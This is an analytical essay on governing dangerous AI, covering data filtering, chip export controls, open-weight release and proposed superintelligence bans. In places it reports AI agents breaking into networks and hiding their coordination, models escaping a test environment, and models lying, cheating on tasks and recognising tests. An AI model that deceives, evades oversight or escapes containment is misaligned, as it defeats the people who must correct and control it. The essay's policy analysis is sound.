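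The agency found that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The agents are dangerous because they are fast, cheap, exhaustive and persistent, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency believed ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It recommended finding and closing services that do not need to be on the internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting fake credentials that set off an alarm when an agent tries them.

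This partly supports Lambert, since the cheap models had sped up familiar attacks without creating a new kind. It also shows that closed models can be misused, because resellers of illicit access get around the account checks. Although the attacks were preventable, a small hospital that has tolerated an old server for years may have neither the staff nor the money to replace it before an agent finds it. The finding also covers only the attacks seen by November, when the best open models were still months behind the ones that broke into AISI's network.

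The advice resembles the physiocrats' approach to grain. When nobody can control the model, a government can still change the conditions in which people use it, so that attempts at misuse fail more often. This is a security mechanism in Foucault's sense, except that the work falls to every possible victim instead of the developer. It works well against hacking, where a defender can repair the target, but much less well against biological weapons, because nobody can quickly make people's bodies resistant to them.

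### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer that cannot control a model after release can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Developers usually try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but a few dozen steps of further training are often enough to bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might help with biological weapons, then used a classifier to choose which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

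Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but they did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods.

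The study has four important limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. An agent that can search the web may find what its developer left out.
- The models were tiny by the standards of 2026. A much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology it was allowed to learn.
- Multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, which is only part of what an attacker needs.
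- The method probably works badly for hacking, because a model learns to find flaws in software largely by learning to write software.

Anthropic reported a weaker result in the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Its filter cut a model's advantage over guessing on harmful questions by about a third. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) later removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000th of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. Encouragingly, this suggests that filtering may remain useful at the frontier. But nobody has shown publicly that filtering keeps a frontier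 model with web access from helping to make a weapon.

Filtering is closer to a capability ban than anything Anthropic or OpenAI does to its hosted models, because it withholds the knowledge from everyone. A vaccine researcher cannot apply for an exemption. However, both the researcher and a well-equipped attacker could train the knowledge back in with a good collection of papers.

A developer can also test the worst case before it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, and OpenAI released the weights. This is the right sort of test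 because it examines the model an attacker could make rather than the one the developer intends. But the developer has to anticipate every later improvement in training methods and tools, since it cannot reverse the release.

### Controlling the chips

Governments can also restrict what developers need to build such models. Training one takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US has required licences to export the best AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a fairly powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

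Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips they could not buy, using them over the internet in foreign data centres that could import them legally. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule applies to the chips, which are plainly goods, so it avoids much of the argument raised by the June order against Fable 5 over whether using a model remotely is an export.

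It is too early to measure the rule's effect, but Moonshot apparently takes it seriously. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it would reach about eight months just before the next one arrives if that takes six months, or about fourteen months if it takes a year.

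This assumes that nobody else releases a better open model in the meantime. The export controls do not apply to Amazon, whose Ergo was about six months behind. As long as American companies also publish their weights, slowing China alone cannot widen the gap much beyond how far the American open models lag.

Chinese developers can also use Chinese-made chips. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, entirely on chips from Huawei. That shows the controls cannot stop a competitive open model from appearing, although they may still make it later, smaller or more expensive.

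Smuggling weakens the controls further. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News. Inspectors can at least look for and count chips, but once a laboratory has used smuggled chips to train a model and published the weights, seizing the chips does not stop others from using that model.

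### Leicht's prediction

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks governments will not accept open release for much longer. In the essay that describes the Fable 5 negotiations, he notes that states have long kept powerful weapons under their own control, and he expects them to treat strong AI the same way. Classifiers reassured American officials about Fable 5, but an open developer cannot offer the same reassurance, because users can train such guardrails out.

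Leicht expects the pressure on open models to begin indirectly, with tighter rules on what government agencies may buy and private talks with the companies that host the models. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so officials can attack them as dangerous, bad for American business and stolen. He does not welcome this, and says he would tolerate much more misuse if more of the world could share in the technology. But he thinks defenders of openness will lose if they rely on old arguments about software, and advises them to work on separating dangerous abilities from general ones in a way that users cannot undo. Data filtering is an early attempt to do this.

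Events in the summer of 2026 partly bore him out. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Huang responded with a letter against restrictions on open models, and by the weekend 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft and IBM. Google and OpenAI signed a day late. Nvidia has a financial interest in opposing such restrictions because it sells chips to companies that run these models.

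Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December is some evidence against the prediction. By Raschka's measure, Ergo matches Fable 5, which the government forced off the market in June after a call from Amazon. That measure is a general score, so it does not show that Ergo is as good at hacking, and Fable 5 was no longer close to the frontier by December. Still, Amazon was able to release Ergo, which suggests that officials may tolerate an open model half a year behind the frontier even if they would not tolerate one at the frontier.

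Leicht is more convincing about what governments want than about what they can do. Washington can stop Amazon from publishing weights and frighten American hosts, but it cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro or make Beijing ban its successors. If it banned the use of Chinese models, law-abiding American companies would comply, but criminals would keep their copies. Leicht answers that a state which controls the chips and the best AI can use both to hold others back. The evidence on smuggling and Huawei suggests this would be much harder than controlling a few companies in California.

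### Why people want open models

People who accept that open models are dangerous can still argue for openness, because researchers can study the inside of an open model and retrain it, which outsiders mostly cannot do with Claude or GPT. *Deep Ignorance* is an example of safety research that requires full access to a model's weights. Openness is usually incomplete, however, because most developers publish the weights but keep the training data secret.

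Open-weight models also benefit customers by increasing competition. The online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American tools to Chinese open models and reported a 90% fall in its coding costs, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Customers who stay with closed models also benefit when their suppliers have to match a cheaper rival.

Defenders also need open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM instead. A filter that cannot tell a victim from an attacker will sometimes block the victim during an emergency. The same article quotes an Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". He is right that a developer who releases weights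 gives up a layer of control, though Anthropic sells a competing product. The Hugging Face case shows that this control can also harm defenders.

The last argument for open weights is independence. A company that had built its service on Fable 5 lost access to the model in a single evening in June because of a dispute it had no part in. A company running Kimi on its own machines would have been unaffected. The same is true of a university, or of a foreign government that does not want the US government to decide which models its hospitals may use. This benefit cannot be separated from the danger, since both arise because nobody can switch the model off.

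A compromise would be to delay open release until defenders have had a stronger closed model for some months. This is roughly what has happened so far, though by accident rather than agreement. A delay makes sense for hacking, because defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities. It achieves much less for biological weapons unless governments use it to stockpile vaccines and improve detection. For biological weapons, it is therefore better to leave the dangerous knowledge out of open models, if the results on filtering training data hold up for frontier models.

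## Proposals to forbid superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence argue that if a system far more capable than people escaped human control, it might be impossible to switch it off or undo the damage. They fear a much larger version of the problem with open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back once people have copied them. They therefore want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to build it safely.

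### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the letter's demands that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The leading developers did not pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk founded a rival company, xAI, the same year.

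A pause of months could end before anyone had learned how to make superintelligence safe, so the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 set conditions instead of a date. Its signatories, eventually tens of thousands of people, wanted governments to forbid developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Anthropic could have ended the pause in its old policy by finishing its own safeguards, but ending the prohibition would require the agreement of scientists and the public. The second condition would also let the people exposed to the risk refuse a system that every expert considered safe. The statement does not specify who would measure either condition or how much agreement is enough.

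A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out how such a ban might operate. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers AI developers nowhere near able to control a superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and the halt could last for decades. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would restrict the training of new ones:

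| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

The draft's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, used roughly four and five times that limit, respectively.

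The coalition would verify compliance by looking for existing AI chips through intelligence work, electricity records, inspections and whistleblowers, and by tracking new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips.

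The 16-chip limit has a definite effect. An H100 running at half its peak speed does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. To reach the upper limit they would need

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. They would reach the lower limit in about a week. The limit would therefore make a forbidden training run painfully slow for a small group of cheats, but it would not stop them from secretly doing smaller runs that need approval.

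Better training methods are harder to contain. If they become three times as efficient each year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what once took 27 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the weakest, because inspectors can't detect an idea by its electricity use or at customs. Scher and colleagues concede that technical progress could make the agreement less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

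### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed national ban, and they introduced the bill on 23 September. They justified it partly by citing break-ins that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had carried out that summer.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the end of the month, the sponsors' press release, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The change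 matters because the best models of 2026 arguably already match people on a broad range of tasks.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and a licensing system:

| Part | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that meet the definition | Nobody may develop or deploy one, and officials supervise the destruction of any that exists |
| Ban on precursors | Systems with any one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy one, even internally |
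| Pause | The most advanced AI | Development stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a review process |
| Approval | Advanced AI after the pause | Developers submit plans beforehand and get final approval before public deployment |

The bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions.

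A person who breaks the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and even a reckless violation can be a crime. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and loss of its charter.

The bill's ban is a prohibition in Foucault's sense. The EU bans some uses of AI but lets companies keep the capability if they have adequate safeguards. Under the bill, no safeguard would make a superintelligence lawful, and a developer could not argue in its defense that a rival had already built one.

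The bill's new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down. This duty is hard to reconcile with the ban on possessing a system that has a precursor trait, because a company that found such a trait in testing and reported it would be admitting that it had built a forbidden system. Unless the law protected companies that reported promptly, the threat of prison would give developers a reason not to test for such traits.

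Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban. But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that week, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he did not know the word's technical meaning, since he was also proposing it as a new name for all AI.

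### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In November Casar called for a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. He then called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it.

The case for banning automated AI research first is that it could speed up progress beyond society's ability to adapt. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software can also improve without waiting for new factories. A ban would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence, and would at first affect only a handful of companies.

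But the process has no clear beginning. An engineer who asks a model to fix a few lines of training code is already using AI to build AI. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. Anthropic has tried to define something similar in its research threshold, but METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed that threshold, while Anthropic thought they had not. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had crossed a similar threshold.

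Congress could more easily forbid particular acts, such as letting a model design a large training run and start it without a person's approval. Inspectors could check a company's records for violations. But employees might soon approve whatever the model proposed, and the company would then comply with the rule while gaining almost all the speed the rule was meant to prevent.

### The argument for a ban

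The case for forbidding superintelligence altogether has three premises:

1. The harm could be irreversible, so nobody could correct the rules after a failure.
2. Nobody can measure when a developer is getting close to the dangerous level.
3. Competition pushes each developer past it.

If all three are true, governments should stop every developer well before that level.

The first premise is an objection to security mechanisms in general, because people improve them by learning from failures. Doctors could improve inoculation because most patients survived and registers recorded the deaths. Engineers improve a filter by studying the attacks that got through. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence permanently removes people from power, they will not be able to tighten its limits afterwards.

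Scher and colleagues think such a failure is likely. Developers train models rather than writing their goals directly, and nobody can fully interpret the billions of weights that training sets. Even the models of 2025 lied and cheated on tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider far above the risk regulators accept in other industries.

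The incidents of 2026 support this only in part. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach and tried to hide their coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People found out and repaired the damage, so developers can learn from smaller failures before a fatal one. Scher and colleagues would reply that the hardest problems appear only in systems too powerful to recover from, so lessons from weaker ones may not carry over. That may be true, but nobody has shown it, and the 10% figure is a collection of opinions. The possibility of irreversible harm is enough to justify a large margin of safety, but the case for a permanent ban also depends on the size of the risk and the prospects for reducing it.

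The evidence for the second premise is much better. Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell whether their 2025 models would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic told investors that it had noticed a major acceleration in research only after it happened. Models also recognise many of the tests meant to measure them. A regulator that waited for proof that the limit was near would probably act too late.

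A court cannot measure the limit either, so a law against superintelligence has to restrict something measurable instead, such as training computation, and set the threshold low enough to allow for error. The harder the limit is to measure, the lower the threshold has to be, and the ban then covers more harmless work. Scher and colleagues openly take this approach and admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

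Most of the evidence for the third premise comes from developers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals had not made one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office. The voluntary delays of the autumn show that competition does not always stop developers from waiting, but those delays lasted only weeks.

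However, competition is a reason for any common rule, including a compulsory audit, so the case for a ban in particular depends on the first two premises. They are good reasons to stop before the limit is visible, but weaker reasons never to start again.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the bill on this point. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, he said that a pause of several years might be necessary but that a permanent, unilateral ban on research was too broad. He preferred a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after demonstrating to an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. Until a developer met that standard, the proposal would forbid as much as the bill, but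 it would give companies a reason to learn how to control such systems and let them proceed without an act of Congress. The 2025 statement is closer to Aguirre's proposal than to the bill because it includes conditions for lifting the ban.

### Definitions that reach today's models

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors say in their press release that today's AI can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. Since one such trait is enough to make a model illegal, the leading developers would be breaking the law on the day the bill took effect.

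The sponsors can reply that they partly intend the bill to cover existing models. Casar said it would "immediately halt" abilities such as developing biochemical weapons, but would not pause all AI, and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A ban that covers existing models can be defended if those models are dangerous, but it is a different proposal from a ban on a future superintelligence, and voters who support one may not support the other.

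The wording is broader than its purpose requires. The ban on possession would apparently cover a security team running an open-weight model that is good at hacking, as Hugging Face did to defend itself in July. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was deceptive, but every current model sometimes misleads people, so a ban on the capacity to deceive could cover nearly all of them. Congress could fix much of this by setting a threshold for each trait, but it would then need tests and would face the measurement problem that made a ban seem necessary.

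### Enforcement across borders

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Marcus thinks such a ban would guarantee that the country fell behind.

In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar answers that Chinese models learn from American ones, so strict American rules and export controls would slow both countries. He also thinks the United States would be more convincing in negotiations if it had already acted. The first point has some force, since distillation requires a better model to copy. But Chinese companies also do their own research, so the rules could slow them without stopping them. The second point depends on whether China fears uncontrolled AI enough to give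 up the chance to lead.

Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Sanders compared an AI treaty to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Each side could count the other's missiles. AI chips are also physical objects, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them, but many have already gone missing. The middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, nearly 9,000 times the number that the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored. Export controls did not prevent that smuggling, and a treaty could not work until those chips were found.

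### What a delay would cost

Superintelligence might also cure diseases, so delaying it could lead to deaths it would have prevented. Bernoulli's method gives a rough estimate of when a delay would still save lives overall. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. A year's delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.076 points.

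| | All deaths preventable | One in ten preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk needed for a ten-year ban | 7.6 points | 0.76 points |
| Result if the ban cuts the risk from 10% to 5% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Result if the ban cuts the risk from 10% to 9% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Result if the ban cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The result also depends on how much safer the delay makes the technology, and a ten-year delay would achieve little if nobody studied the problem during that time. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI, which reduces the loss, but they count losing the benefits of more advanced systems as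 a drawback of their plan.

A version of D'Alembert's objection also applies here. A healthy child and an 85-year-old with cancer could both accept every number in the table and still want opposite policies.

### Power to decide what is forbidden

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column, accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but warns that the bill would let one federal department decide which systems may proceed. A president could use that power to favour friendly companies, and the threat of dissolution would make it hard for any company to resist.

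Supporters can answer that a few chief executives currently make these decisions for everyone. The government showed in June 2026 that it can withdraw a model without such a law, and a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would improve on that. But the bill's breadth makes abuse easier, because if nearly every advanced model has a forbidden trait, officials can choose whom to prosecute. A narrower rule would leave them less discretion but would become outdated sooner.

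The draft treaty concentrates power further. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and could add others as they saw fit. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they expect fewer than if AI development continues as it is.

Exemptions would raise the same problem. Safety researchers need dangerous models to study, and vaccine laboratories need restricted biological knowledge. Intelligence agencies would surely ask for an exemption too. If they got one, the most dangerous work could continue in secret government laboratories, which are even harder for outsiders to inspect than Anthropic. A ban therefore needs officials to approve exceptions and inspectors to check that people stay within them. Foucault's observation that the three mechanisms support one another applies even to the strictest rule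 proposed.

### Two precedents from biology

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. Most laboratories used a relative of a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if an altered strain escaped.

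Scientists widely respected the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside, or both. A few experiments remained forbidden. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years when the feared harms did not appear.

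The episode shows that researchers can stop work before anyone is hurt and that a prohibition can be replaced by graded safeguards. It is weak evidence of whether AI companies would do the same. The moratorium lasted about seven months, involved a fairly small community and began before there was a biotechnology industry with investors. The danger also turned out to be smaller than feared, so nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm. Biologists could also weaken the organism they were studying. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence deny that AI developers have any equivalent, and the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment are some evidence for their view.

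The Biological Weapons Convention, which was meant to be permanent, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined, promising never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

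The convention has made biological weapons disreputable enough that no government openly claims to have them. It also shows that a country can sign a ban and cheat on a vast scale if nobody is allowed to inspect it. An AI treaty would not necessarily fail in the same way, because frontier training needs large amounts of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax in an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues based their plan on that difference.

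In other respects, AI would be harder to ban than biological weapons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because their military value was doubtful, whereas the American and Chinese governments both expect advanced AI to make their countries richer and stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention also lets a vaccine laboratory keep a microbe that would be illegal in a weapons factory, because legality depends on purpose. People who want to forbid superintelligence cannot offer governments that compromise, because they fear the system whatever its owner intends.
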